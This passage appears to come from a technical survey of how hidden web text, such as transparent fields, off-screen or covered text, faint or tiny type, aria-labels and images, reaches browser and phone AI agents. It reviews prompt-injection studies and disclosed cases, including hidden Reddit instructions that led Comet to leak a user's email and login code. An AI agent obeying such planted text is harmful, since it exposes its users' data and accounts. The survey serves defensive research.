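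Brave reported the problem on 14 October, and the report was closed three days later. Chaikin and Sahib say that Opera closed it as "Not Applicable", while Opera says that its system rejected it for lack of written steps. Opera's staff found the report on 20 October and had a fix in production that evening. Opera also mentions separating the user's request from page content more effectively, which would make the model less likely to obey hidden text, though the text might still reach it.

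Chaikin and Sahib report in an earlier post, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, that the Fellou browser, unlike some others, showed some resistance to hidden instructions, though it followed visible ones. Fellou may have filtered out the hidden text, or its model may have treated it as untrusted.

#### Transparent form fields

In *EIA* (Environmental Injection Attack), Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) attacked SeeAct by planting form fields as well as instructions. SeeAct plans from the screenshot in its first stage and also reads the HTML in its second. They assume the attacker controls part of the site's code, either as a dishonest developer or through a contaminated software library that an honest developer has installed.

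The researchers took 177 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, in which the agent had to enter personal data such as a name or an email address. They added a transparent field near the real one, with a short text presenting it as the right place for that data. In the most effective version, the false field was a copy of the real one, with this text in an HTML attribute. When the agent typed into the false field, a script sent off the data and removed the field, and the agent continued its task.

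The agent gave away a particular piece of personal data in up to 70% of steps. SeeAct's screenshot stage worked normally throughout, correctly deciding from the page to enter the recipient's name. The error came at the next stage, where the model had to match that description to an HTML element and chose the wrong one of two similar fields.

Liao and colleagues also tried to make the agent type in the user's whole request, for instance a flight booking with dates, route and email address. This never worked when the fields were fully transparent, but with faintly visible fields the success rate rose to 16% with GPT-4V. The instruction was in the HTML in both versions, but the agent had to plan to type out the whole request, and it planned from the screenshot.

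The 70% figure shows that transparent text can harm SeeAct, even though its plans might never mention a code word that a tester puts in a transparent element. Transparent elements can even affect an agent that sees only screenshots. An invisible button on top of a visible one catches the click, an old trick against human visitors known as clickjacking. No text from the button reaches the model, but the click still goes where the attacker wants.

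#### An invisible checkbox in a survey

Survey researchers hide items to catch AI agents that fill in questionnaires for pay. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) gave an online survey a checkbox with zero opacity, whose label asked respondents to confirm that they had read something. They also added hidden instructions. One of these, in a box too small to show it, told the respondent to mention a certain flavour of ice cream. Nine agents each took the survey 40 times in January and February 2026.

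Five of the agents ran on Nanobrowser, an open-source browser extension, and received only DOM content. The other four were commercial products that worked from screenshots as well as HTML.

| Agent | Input | Ticked the invisible checkbox | Followed the clipped instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in Nanobrowser | DOM only | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-4o in Nanobrowser | DOM only | 80% | 100% |
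| Qwen 3 Coder 30B in Nanobrowser | DOM only | 70% | 100% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B in Nanobrowser | DOM only | 60% | 100% |
| Ministral 3 14B in Nanobrowser | DOM only | 50% | 100% |
| Browser Use v1 | Screenshots and HTML | 100% | 0% |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | Screenshots and HTML | 58% | 0% |
| Perplexity Comet | Screenshots and HTML | 15% | 0% |
| GPT Agent | Screenshots and HTML | 3% | 0% |

The checkbox clearly reached all five DOM-only agents. They shared the same extension, so the spread from 50% to 95% probably comes more from the models than from their input. A model may well have received the box in every run and ticked it in only half. The researchers had also told all the agents to ignore ambiguous or embedded commands, which would have lowered the rates.

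The four hybrid agents behaved so differently that knowing an agent is hybrid is little help in predicting whether it will tick the box. GPT Agent ticked it in one of 40 runs and Browser Use in all 40. The models behind GPT Agent and Comet may have relied mainly on the screenshot, where the box was not visible, or their programs may have removed transparent elements before the model read anything. The results are consistent with either explanation.

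Browser Use's score is odd because its older source code treats an element with zero opacity as invisible. The cloud service that Rilla and colleagues tested may run different code, or the transparent style may have been on a container around the checkbox, which a check of the checkbox's own opacity would miss. Either way, it would be unwise to rely on a filter in the source code without testing the product.

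The clipped instruction about ice cream separated the two groups most clearly. The DOM-only agents mentioned ice cream in all 200 of their runs, and the hybrid agents in none of their 160. None of the nine agents ever followed a second clipped instruction in the survey, which asked for a copy of the agent's prompt, although the DOM-only agents had presumably received it in the same way. An answer about ice cream fits easily into a box for general feedback, but even a small model can recognize a request for its prompt as suspicious, and the researchers had told the agents to stay in character.

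### Text outside the viewport

Text positioned far beyond the page's top or left edge never appears in a screenshot, even of the full page, because a full-page capture covers only the area a visitor can scroll to. Text placed far below or to the right usually extends that area, so a visitor may come across it.

The page's code contains off-screen text in full. The rendered text includes it too, because an element outside the viewport still counts as rendered, according to SuikaWiki's notes. The accessibility tree also includes it, as W3C's example of a heading above the top of the page shows. Developers often put headings and links for screen readers off-screen, so an agent program that deleted all off-screen text would lose those too.

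In the survey, two instructions lay far to the left of the page, and no agent followed either in any of the 360 runs. Nanobrowser may have filtered them out, but the models may also have received them and not followed them. The agents ignored nearly all the near-white instructions too, which a program that reads the DOM normally passes on. One of the off-screen instructions was on the same page as a near-white one, and both told the agent to replace an answer with an unrelated text. With Wu and colleagues' more forceful wording, off-screen text succeeded in 94.5% of runs.

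Whether an agent sees text below the first screen depends as much on the task as on the agent's design. If a shopper asks for the lamp to be put in the basket, a screenshot-based agent can click the button on the first screen and finish without seeing the sentence among the reviews. If the shopper asks what customers think of the lamp, the agent has to scroll to the reviews, where it sees the sentence like any other text. An accessibility-tree agent normally has the sentence from the start in both cases. A text reader that lists only the viewport, as Browser Use does by default, has to scroll to see it.

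A full-page capture lets a screenshot-based agent read text further down the page without scrolling, if the text is still legible after the image is shrunk. The capture doesn't expand panels that scroll separately. If a shop shows its reviews in a small box with its own scroll bar, the capture contains only the reviews showing at the time, and the agent has to scroll inside the box to read the rest.

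For programs that read a page's text, where a passage sits in the code can matter more than where it appears on the screen. Wu and colleagues planted text at the start, in the middle or at the end of a long page and checked whether ChatGPT could read it out. It could in 21 of 25 trials when the text came first, but in none when it came in the middle or at the end, because the plugin cut off long pages. CSS can place the first sentence in the code at the bottom of the page or beyond its top edge, and a program that cuts off long pages would still include it.

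### Covered text

The lamp page's cookie notice covers the sentence without changing it, so a program that checks only the sentence's styles and position will treat it as visible. Raw HTML and rendered text contain the sentence, and the accessibility tree usually does too. A simple banner doesn't remove the sentence from the tree, but a properly built modal dialog, which blocks the rest of the page until the visitor responds, does. The browser makes everything behind the dialog inert and leaves it out of the tree.

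Text covered by a notice is often hidden from a screenshot-based agent only temporarily. The agent may have to close the notice before it can click anything, and the next screenshot then shows the text. If the notice sticks to the bottom of the window, scrolling is enough to reveal the text, because the page moves while the notice stays in place.

The usual way to check for covered text is hit testing, which finds the topmost element at a given point. Browsers use it to deliver mouse clicks to the right element, and they also make it available to programs. To test the sentence, a program picks several points along it and looks up the topmost element at each. The text at a point is uncovered if the lookup returns the sentence's own element or something inside it, and covered if it returns the cookie notice. Playwright runs a check like this before each click, so that the click doesn't land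 on a notice in front of the button.

Hit testing works well for clicks, but it is less reliable as a test of what people can see:

- A transparent element can receive clicks, so the test reports it as being on top. Text with zero opacity passes, and an invisible layer over ordinary text makes that text seem covered.
- A page can tell the browser to let clicks pass through an element. If the cover has this setting, the test looks straight through it and reports the hidden sentence as uncovered. Rilla and colleagues gave their planted survey text the same setting so that nobody could click on it by accident, and a hit test would report whatever lay behind the text instead.
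- The test works only inside the viewport, so the program has to scroll to check the rest of the page.
- A few sample points can miss a cover that hides only some of the words.

Browser Use compares elements' positions in the painting order, which avoids the problem with clicks but still requires judging whether the element in front is opaque.

Commenters usually can't cover text, but forums such as Reddit offer spoiler tags, which hide, say, a film's ending until a reader clicks on it. The text is already in the page, covered by a block of colour or something similar.

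In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment, then had a user click the button for summarising the page in Comet, Perplexity's browser. Comet passed part of the page, including the hidden comment, straight to its model without marking it as a stranger's text. With no further action from the user, the assistant looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply on Reddit. An attacker could then have taken over the Perplexity account.

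This single demonstration shows that the text reached the model, but not how often the model would obey it, because the researchers give no success rate. They reported the problem to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity had an initial fix in place on 27 July, but a retest the next day found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested the problem was gone. After publishing their post on 20 August, Chaikin and Sahib found that the fix still did not fully stop attacks of this kind.

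Removing covered text before the model reads it would have stopped this attack, but the assistant would also lose text it sometimes needs. Someone who asks for a summary of a film discussion may want the spoilers included, and someone who asks about a shop's returns policy may need text from a closed panel. A screenshot-based agent can still reveal both by clicking, and its user can see it do so.

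## Text too faint or too small for people to notice

The browser paints two of the lamp shop's ten sentences in plain view, one in pale grey and one in 4-pixel type, so an ordinary screenshot contains both. Shoppers overlook the grey sentence because it is almost the colour of the page, and the other because its letters look like specks. A screenshot-based agent may read both, one or neither.

Agents that read the page's code normally get faint and tiny text, because a string of text in the DOM has no colour or size of its own. Those are set by styles, which most programs don't pass on. Rendered text and the accessibility tree normally include it too, and the text-reading plugin that Wu and colleagues tested followed nearly all instructions hidden in either way. A DOM-based program could work out the contrast and size of each piece of text and drop what people can't see, but the older Browser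 Use code doesn't. Whether faint or tiny text reaches a screenshot-based agent depends on the image and the model.

### Measuring faintness

Web designers already have a measure of faintness, because pale text is a problem for people with poor eyesight. W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) define the contrast ratio through relative luminance, a number from 0 for black to 1 for white. A screen colour consists of a red, a green and a blue value, each from 0 to 255. To convert a value to an amount of light, divide it by 255 to get c, then apply:

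amount of light = c ÷ 12.92 if c is at most 0.04045, otherwise ((c + 0.055) ÷ 1.055)^2.4

The luminance of a colour weights the three amounts by how bright each looks to people, and the contrast ratio compares two luminances:

luminance L = 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue

contrast ratio = (L of the lighter colour + 0.05) ÷ (L of the darker colour + 0.05)

The 0.05 allows for room light reflecting off the screen.

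Text in the colour #F5F5F5 on white has a contrast ratio of about 1.09:1, below the guidelines' minimum of 4.5:1 for normal text and 3:1 for large type. F5 is hexadecimal for 245, so red, green and blue are all 245 and c is 0.961. The formula gives 0.913 for each, and because the weights add up to 1, the luminance is also 0.913. White has a luminance of 1, so the contrast ratio is 1.05 ÷ 0.963.

| Text and background | Contrast ratio |
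|---|---|
| Black on white | 21:1 |
| #767676, the palest grey that passes on white | 4.54:1 |
| Black at 20% opacity on white | 1.61:1 |
| The standard web colour "lightblue" on "yellow" | 1.42:1 |
| Grey 12 levels darker than white, on white | 1.11:1 |
| #F5F5F5 on white, the same as black at 4% opacity | 1.09:1 |
| Grey 12 levels lighter than black, on black | 1.07:1 |
| Black at 2% opacity on white | 1.04:1 |

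The contrast ratio depends only on brightness, and blue contributes just 7% of that. Light blue and yellow therefore have a ratio of only 1.42:1, although their blue values are 230 levels apart. People can easily tell large patches of the two colours apart, but they see fine detail mainly through differences in brightness, so thin letters in these colours are hard to read. A model receives the blue value just as it receives red and green. So a low contrast ratio is a reasonable sign that people will struggle to read a text, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a model will.

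### Why a model can pick up what people overlook

A model receives a screenshot as a grid of numbers. Its image encoder, which converts pictures into a form a language model can use, usually divides the grid into squares of perhaps 14 or 16 pixels a side. It multiplies the pixel values in each square by weights learned in training and adds up the results. In an empty white square, every value is 255. If a near-white letter (#F5F5F5) crosses the square, some of the values are 245, so the sums change slightly, and later layers can amplify the difference. This arithmetic sets no minimum contrast beyond the smallest possible step, one level in 255.

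*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate Android phones, cites earlier research finding that people typically fail to detect text below about 5% opacity under normal viewing conditions. Faint text is even harder to see on a dim or reflective screen. People also look at only part of a page and rarely study an empty margin, whereas the encoder processes every square of the screenshot.

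The encoder can detect faint text more easily on web pages than in photographs because web pages often have perfectly flat backgrounds. In a photograph, texture and camera noise make neighbouring pixels differ by several levels, which may hide a letter 10 levels darker than its surroundings, while a plain white page has no such variation.

A model may still fail to read the letter. Zhang and colleagues write that vision-language models process all pixel information "indiscriminately", but they do not test this directly. An encoder condenses hundreds of pixel values into each token, and its training determines which differences it preserves. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that encoders compress images so much that fine detail is lost. A program may also save the screenshot in a format such as JPEG, which discards small differences to reduce the file size.

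### When shrinking destroys small type

If an agent program or model provider shrinks a 2,560-pixel-wide screenshot to 1,280, everything in it becomes half as high:

4 pixels × 1,280 ÷ 2,560 = 2 pixels

A lower-case "e" needs about five rows of pixels to show clearly, because it has three horizontal strokes with two gaps between them, so text two pixels high is illegible. Halving an image's width and height typically replaces each block of four pixels with their average, which blurs the strokes and gaps into grey. Enlarging the image afterwards cannot restore the letters, but zooming in the browser before taking the screenshot can make them legible, because the browser redraws them at the larger size.

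The averaging also makes faint text fainter if its strokes are thin. Halving the image mixes a one-pixel #F5F5F5 stroke on a white background with an equal amount of white. This raises its pixel value from 245 to 250 and lowers its contrast ratio from 1.09:1 to 1.04:1. Strokes several pixels wide keep most of their original contrast.

*Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reading illegible text, tested how small a letter current and older models can read in clean, computer-generated text. Most of the commercial models it tested read at least 90% of characters correctly down to about 5 pixels. Older models needed larger text to reach 90%: 6.0 pixels for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, 6.3 for GPT-5, 6.6 for o3 and 7.2 for GPT-4o. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra got 27% of characters right, Kimi K2.6 got 40% and GPT-5 got 11%.

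If these limits hold for screenshots, halving a 2,560-pixel capture would have roughly the following effect with a recent model:

| Type size in the capture | Size after halving | What the model can probably read |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 2 pixels | Nothing |
| 8 pixels | 4 pixels | Scattered characters |
| 10 pixels | 5 pixels | About nine characters in ten |
| 16 pixels | 8 pixels | Nearly everything |

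If the model read nine characters in ten correctly, it would make two or three mistakes in the code-word sentence and could probably still make out "teapot", but it could not if it read only a quarter of them correctly. The lamp page's 4-pixel sentence is therefore borderline legible even in a full-size screenshot, at least for the models in *Hawkeye*.

The table gives sizes in pixels of the captured image, which may differ from the sizes in the page's style sheet. On a high-density display, a capture 2,560 pixels wide may show a page only 1,280 layout units wide. Text set at 4 pixels in the style sheet is then 8 pixels high in the capture and 4 after the capture is halved. A tester who looks only at the style sheet may therefore misjudge the size of the text the model receives by a factor of two.

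*Know When to Zoom* (2026) measured the effect of shrinking by placing text on images of several sizes. It defined the readable size as roughly the type size above which a model reads more than half of the text correctly. On the smallest image, the readable size was 6 pixels or less for every model. Most services shrank the two largest images, and the readable size was larger on the images they shrank. Wherever a service shrank images, type size measured in the tokens the model received fit the results much better than type size in original pixels, as one would expect if legibility depends on the size of the letters after shrinking.

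Shrinking doesn't explain everything, though. One service hosting a Qwen model left the three smaller images at full size, yet the text size the model needed for reading still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels as the images got larger. Small text may be harder for some models to find or read in a large image even when no pixels are lost. Screenshots are large, so web agents probably need larger text than tests on small images suggest.

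The effect of shrinking an image also depends on how its letters are drawn. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) tested ten people on 300 images that each contained two texts, one made of fine outlines and the other of broad shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, they read 99.7% of the outlined texts and 96.3% of the shaded ones. At 64 by 64, they read none of the outlined texts but 98.7% of the shaded ones. These results are for people, but shrinking an image for a model would also remove the fine outlines. Resizing can also reveal text if someone has designed an image so that words stand out only in the smaller version.

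Even legible small print can be harder for a model to use. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares models' accuracy on plain text and on the same content drawn as an image. In a test of type from 9 to 48 points, most of the nine models were markedly less accurate on the images at the smallest size. The benchmark doesn't test planted instructions, but an agent could likewise receive a tiny instruction and only partly understand it.

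Providers or developers can defend against very small type by shrinking screenshots. Most of the tiny text that Khodayari and colleagues counted on the open web was probably meant for software that reads the page's text anyway, since no screenshot could show letters of one pixel or less as words. But pale text at an ordinary size looks almost the same when a screenshot is halved in size, and an agent whose screenshots are too small to show 8-pixel type will also miss legitimate small print, such as delivery charges.

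### Faint text that models have read

The best-known case in a browser product involves Perplexity's Comet, which lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image on a page, in faint light blue text on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot of the page, Comet extracted the text and passed it to its model together with the user's question, without marking which was which, and the model followed the hidden instructions using the browser's tools. The researchers reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October.

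They could not tell how Comet extracted the words from the picture. They suspect it used optical character recognition (OCR), separate software that converts images of text into text. OCR programs often turn an image into pure black and white before reading it, using a different brightness cutoff for each small area. This can turn a slight difference in colour into crisp letters. If Comet worked this way, its model received the faint text as ordinary text, so the model's own ability to read faint text in images made no difference.

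Like the spoiler-tag case, this is a single demonstration without a success rate. It also matters to developers of text-reading agents, because a filter on the page's text would have missed these instructions. The words were in an image, and the user brought them into the conversation by taking a screenshot.

Zhang and colleagues provide the numbers that the Comet case lacks, though for Android phones. A malicious app with permission to draw over other apps covered the screen with a transparent window containing the harmless phrase "This is a line of text" at opacities from 2% to 20%. The researchers ran 20 trials for each model and opacity to check whether the model extracted the phrase from the screenshot.

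| Model | 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GLM-4V | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The models extracted the phrase in 596 of 600 trials. Even AutoGLM-Phone, a small model with 9 billion parameters, missed it only three times. Because nearly every cell is at the maximum, the experiment shows only that the models' limit for this phrase is below 2% opacity. At that opacity, black text on white has a contrast ratio of 1.04:1, lower than the lamp page's sentence would have in #F5F5F5.

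Like the code word on the lamp page, the phrase contains no instruction, so the test measures only whether the text reaches the agent. For web agents, whether the agent can read the text matters more than how the text was delivered, because a website can show faint text by choosing a pale colour, without an overlay or special permission.

The evidence that people cannot see the text is weaker than the evidence that models can. It relies on a 5% threshold from earlier research, but the table includes values up to 20%. Zhang and colleagues write that low-opacity text remains faintly visible on close inspection.

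To get around this, they also hid the icon of the messaging app WeChat in a blank white image, using small changes in colour that left the brightness the same. According to the study, people saw a uniform white image, while the models recognised the icon. Light blue on yellow is useful to an attacker because of the same difference between what people and models see. The contrast formula would give the WeChat image a ratio of about 1:1, the same as if it contained no text.

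#### Testing both the agent and the person

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested both agents and people in *When Agents See Differently*. They altered 13 open-source Android apps to show faint text at the top of the screen, on either side of the front camera. The text's red, green and blue values differed from the background's by 12 levels, giving a contrast ratio of about 1.11:1 on white and 1.07:1 on black. The text directed the agent to a decoy button behind the camera, where the phone's owner could hardly see it but a screenshot showed it.

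In the study, agents pressed the decoy in 67.2% of tasks overall, but that figure includes three text-only agents, which were attacked through the accessibility tree rather than with faint pixels. The relevant agent is AppAgent, which worked from screenshots alone. Using Qwen3.5-Flash or GPT-4o, it pressed the decoy in 56% to 84% of tasks, depending on the model and task type, and in 67% on average.

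AppAgent's rate reflects the faint text and the decoy button together, so it doesn't cleanly measure how often the model read the text. There is some evidence that the text mattered, as AppAgent pressed the decoy in 62.1% of tasks with both faint messages and 50.9% with only the more effective one. In some tasks, the attack worked on a prepared screenshot but failed in the running app. In 63.8% of these cases for agents that use images, the agent had not recognised the planted content, although it was still in the screenshot. Slight changes in contrast, size or surroundings were enough to make agents miss it.

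The researchers also report that small models such as Gemma 4 E4B often ignored the faint text, and suggest that these models shrink or compress images more heavily. This explanation fits the averaging described above, but they did not test it separately. Gemma's rates of 76% to 86% with M3A, a hybrid agent, don't confirm it or rule it out, because M3A also receives information about the interface as text.

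When 186 people looked at a screenshot containing the faint text, 88.7% reported nothing unusual. The others mentioned things like a missing back button, but not the text. The researchers then pointed out where the text was. Even so, 37.1% of the participants failed to make it out, and roughly another 21.5% needed a brighter screen or a closer zoom. The rest, roughly two in five, could presumably see it without help. Nine more people used the app on their own phones. None noticed the text, and two could faintly see it once they knew where it was.

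Many people can therefore see text at a contrast ratio of about 1.1:1 if someone points it out, but they don't notice it unprompted. Nobody points it out to an agent's user, so for them it is hardly better than invisible text. Someone who deliberately checks a page has a fair chance of finding it, particularly after increasing the contrast.

Phones have a further blind spot, which doesn't depend on faintness. A screenshot is rectangular, but many phone screens have rounded corners, so a screenshot contains pixels that the glass never shows. If a corner has radius R, the hidden strip at a distance y below the top edge has this width:

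hidden width = R − √(R² − (R − y)²)

On a Google Pixel 4, the screen's rounded corners have a radius of 132 pixels, so 12 pixels below the top edge, each corner hides a strip about 77 pixels wide. Zhang and colleagues put a short command there, and all five agents they tested read it. Web agents in a desktop browser don't have this problem with the page, but an agent on a phone could read text that its user couldn't see at any brightness.

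### Faint and tiny text that models have missed

Li, Ma and colleagues report that models did much worse at reading such text. They built SmuggleBench, a set of 1,700 images in which harmful text is disguised so that people can read it but automated moderators can't. That is the opposite of hiding instructions from people, but two of the nine kinds of disguise, tiny text and low-contrast text, are also used on the lamp page. Each has 200 images. They asked each model to transcribe any text in the image and then judge whether the image was safe.

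The reported "attack success rate" is the share of images that the model judged safe, so it does not measure whether the model obeyed instructions. The extraction rate is the relevant figure for whether hidden text reaches the model. It is the share of images for which the model's answer contained every character of the hidden text.

| Model | Tiny text extracted | Low-contrast text extracted |
|---|---|---|
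| GPT-5 | 18.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 26.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 25.9% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 23.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 25.1% | 6.5% |

The extraction rate gives no partial credit, so a model that misses one character of a long text scores the same as a model that reads no text at all, although it might still understand the message. The tiny texts came from online communities that try to get past moderators, so the collection probably favours images that are hard for machines to read.

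A smaller test, on a tenth of the benchmark, included newer models. The published percentages are consistent with 19 images of tiny text and 16 of low-contrast text. On tiny text, Gemini 3 Flash extracted 63.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 57.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 42.1% and GPT-5 15.8%. One image changes these scores by about five points, but Gemini 3 Pro extracted the text from eight more images than GPT-5. Low-contrast text was still hard for the models to read. None extracted more than a quarter of it, and most extracted one or two of the 16 texts.

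Three of these models also took the Android test, with the opposite result:

| Model | Faint phrase on a phone screen, 2% opacity | Low-contrast text in SmuggleBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 of 20 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 of 20 | 12.5% |

The models are the same, so the images must account for most of the difference. Li, Ma and colleagues put each low-contrast text into a natural image, matched its colour to the brightness of the area around it, rotated it to fit and added noise to break up the shapes of the letters. The Android phrase was a plain line of text on a phone interface, without added noise. It is unclear how easily people could read the text in the natural images. At least two of three annotators had to be able to read each one, but Li, Ma and colleagues call the embedded text imperceptible in their appendix.

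A web page is usually much more like the phone screen. Text in #F5F5F5 on a white product page has a flat background, straight lines and a standard font, so the Android result is the better guide to whether it reaches a screenshot-based agent. SmuggleBench is more relevant to pale text over a photograph or patterned background, which a model may well miss. Neither test has published results for the newest models, although *Hawkeye* covers how well GPT-6 Astra reads small type.

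SmuggleBench also offers some evidence on whether models overlook such text or are unable to read it. When the researchers gave Qwen3-VL 235B a longer prompt telling it to look for tiny details and transcribe all text, however small or blurred, its extraction rate rose only from 25.1% to 30.2% for tiny text and from 6.5% to 8.5% for low-contrast text. Training a smaller Qwen model on half of the benchmark raised its rate on the other half from 26.5% to 44.6% for tiny text, but only from 3.1% to 4.6% for low-contrast text. Noise that breaks up faint letters seems to remove information that neither prompting nor training can restore.

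#### An audit of hidden information on websites

*On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) may be weaker evidence that agents miss hidden text than it first appears. In the study, an agent looked for dark patterns, which are designs that mislead or obstruct users, on the websites of 100 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The agent was GPT-5 running in Browser Use 0.9.5, with both screenshots and the DOM. It followed each site's procedure for requesting one's own data. Two researchers had already annotated the sites.

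The agent found 40.5% of the "hidden information" cases that annotators had marked (recall), and 85% of the cases it reported were correct (precision). The published percentages match 17 cases found out of 42. They cover only the sites where the agent completed the procedure, about 87%.

Sun and colleagues, however, define the category as information that a design disguises or presents as irrelevant, which has little to do with faint or tiny letters. Their examples include links that don't look like links, details inside collapsed sections, and a privacy page that omits a request method listed elsewhere on the site. An agent may miss such a case because it never opened a section or failed to compare two pages. The 40.5% therefore doesn't show how often screenshot-based agents miss pale or tiny text.

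The study by Sun and colleagues is useful as a warning against relying on agents to notice concealment. GPT-5 had both the screenshot and Browser Use's DOM input, which would have contained a disguised link's words however the link looked, yet it often failed to report that something was hidden. A model may process pale text from the element list without detecting that people can't see it on the page. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents need one explicit step to open collapsed content and another to compare the DOM with the screenshot.

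## Text in labels, custom fonts and images

Two of the lamp shop's ten sentences remain. One is in the aria-label of the basket button, so it is in the page's code but not on the screen. The other is in the small print on the lamp's box in the photograph, so it appears only on the screen. A custom font can make the screen show a different sentence from the one in the code at the same place.

Filters that look for faint, tiny or off-screen text don't help much here. An aria-label has no colour or size to check, a custom font can draw its letters in ordinary black type, and the browser does not treat words in a photograph as text.

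| Where the sentence is | Raw HTML | Rendered text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aria-label of a button | Yes | No | Yes, as the button's name | No |
| Hidden element that names a button | Yes | Usually not | Yes, as the button's name | No |
| Alt text of a photograph | Yes | No | Yes, as the image's name | Only if the photograph fails to load |
| Visible text marked aria-hidden | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
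| Character codes under a custom font | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, other words appear |
| Letters drawn by a custom font | No | No | No | Yes |
| Inside a photograph | No | No | Only if the alt text repeats it | Yes, if legible |
| Drawn on a canvas | At most in a script | No | No | Yes |

### How a button gets its name

The accessibility tree gives most elements a name, and the browser has to decide what that name is. W3C's draft sets the order in which it tries the possible sources. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

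1. If the element is hidden and nothing refers to it, it has no name.
2. If it has an aria-labelledby attribute, which points to other elements on the page, the browser joins the text of those elements.
3. If it has an aria-label attribute, the browser uses the attribute's value.
4. If HTML has its own kind of label for the element, such as the alt text of an image, the browser uses that.
5. If the element is of a kind that can take its name from its contents, such as a button, the browser uses the text inside it.
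6. If all else fails, the browser uses the tooltip that appears when the mouse rests on the element.

The browser stops at the first source that yields any text. The basket button contains the words "Add to basket", which the browser would use at step 5, but it finds the aria-label first, at step 3. The button's name is therefore "The code word is teapot", and an accessibility-tree agent receives a line with that name and a reference it can use to click the button. A screenshot-based agent sees a button that reads "Add to basket".

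The browser doesn't draw a label stored in an attribute, because attributes have no box on the page. These labels exist to supply words that the page doesn't show. A button with only a magnifying glass on it needs the name "Search" for blind visitors, so an invisible label isn't suspicious in itself.

Replacing a button's name can make the attack fail, because an agent looking for "Add to basket" may no longer find it. Some programs also print the text inside the button, but others don't. An attacker can avoid this problem by putting the text in the element's description instead, which the browser takes from other attributes without changing the name. According to *Building Browser Agents*, programs that request tree snapshots pass on each element's description along with its role and name.

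Whether a DOM-based agent receives an aria-label depends on how its program reads the page. Raw HTML contains the aria-label, but innerText and textContent omit it. A program that builds a list of elements has good reason to include aria-labels, because an icon button would otherwise be a blank line.

A customer who writes a review cannot add an aria-label to the shop's button. Alt text is easier to control, since some sites ask people who upload photographs to describe them. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions in alt attributes on the open web, and eight in page titles. A title appears in the browser's tab, outside the page, so a screenshot of the page doesn't include it, but an accessibility tree often has it in the first line.

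It is less clear whether models follow text in labels. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) hid instructions in about 140 web pages, using one of eight methods on each, and asked two models to summarize the pages. Llama 4 Scout followed the instruction on 41 pages and Gemma 9B on 22. None of those pages had the instruction in an aria-label or alt text. On 17 of Llama's 41 pages, it was in the description in the page's metadata.

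This is weak evidence that labels are harmless. The models received the full HTML and the visible text, so a label was one attribute among many in the markup, whereas an accessibility tree presents it as the name of a button. The sample was also small. If the methods were spread evenly, each had 17 or 18 pages, and a method that works 10% of the time would have about a one in six chance of failing on all of them.

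### Hidden text as a name, and visible text without one

The first step in the list makes an exception for hidden elements that another element refers to, so a button can take its name from a paragraph hidden with display:none. W3C allows this so that page authors can write labels for screen readers without showing them.

Browsers long disagreed about how much hidden text to include in an element's accessible name. *Accessible name computation in Chromium chapter III* (2023), from Igalia, a company that works on browser engines, describes a test with a text box and a hidden container holding the letters a, b, c and d. The page also hid a with aria-hidden and b with its own style. Chrome named the text box "bcd", Firefox named it "abcd" and WebKit named it "d".

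Leaving out the parts that an author had hidden separately would have been hard, because browsers save time by discarding that information early. Igalia also tried using the hidden element's innerText, but this returned nothing for text under visibility:hidden and would have changed the names on existing pages. W3C settled on including everything inside the hidden element, even parts marked aria-hidden, and Igalia changed Chromium to match.

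Some filters therefore let hidden text through. A program may delete hidden paragraphs from the page's text but still take button names from the browser, so the text of a deleted paragraph comes back as a button's name.

The aria-hidden attribute normally has the opposite effect. According to MDN's *ARIA*, it removes an element and everything inside it from the accessibility tree without hiding anything visually. Developers use it for decorative icons and for text that a screen reader would otherwise read twice. If the lamp shop marked the line "Delivery costs extra" this way, shoppers and screenshot-based agents would see the line, but an accessibility-tree agent would not. That agent may then accept a price that its user would have questioned, even though nobody planted an instruction.

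Web developers are not supposed to use aria-hidden on anything that can receive keyboard focus, and Chromium corrects for pages that do. So an agent that reads the accessibility tree will usually find the basket button, even if a warning next to it is missing from the tree.

### Two attacks through the accessibility tree

Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, tested an agent that ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in BrowserGym, an open-source framework. At each step, BrowserGym gives the model the user's goal, the page's accessibility tree and a list of permitted actions. They ran an automated search for text strings that would make the model take a chosen action, such as clicking a banner advert on a tour company's site or closing the tab on Google Translate.

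They prepared one string for each of five real websites and tested it with 200 different user requests per site. The agent took the planted action in at least 83% of cases on every site. It resisted most often when the request had one obvious answer, such as a request to follow the tour company on Twitter.

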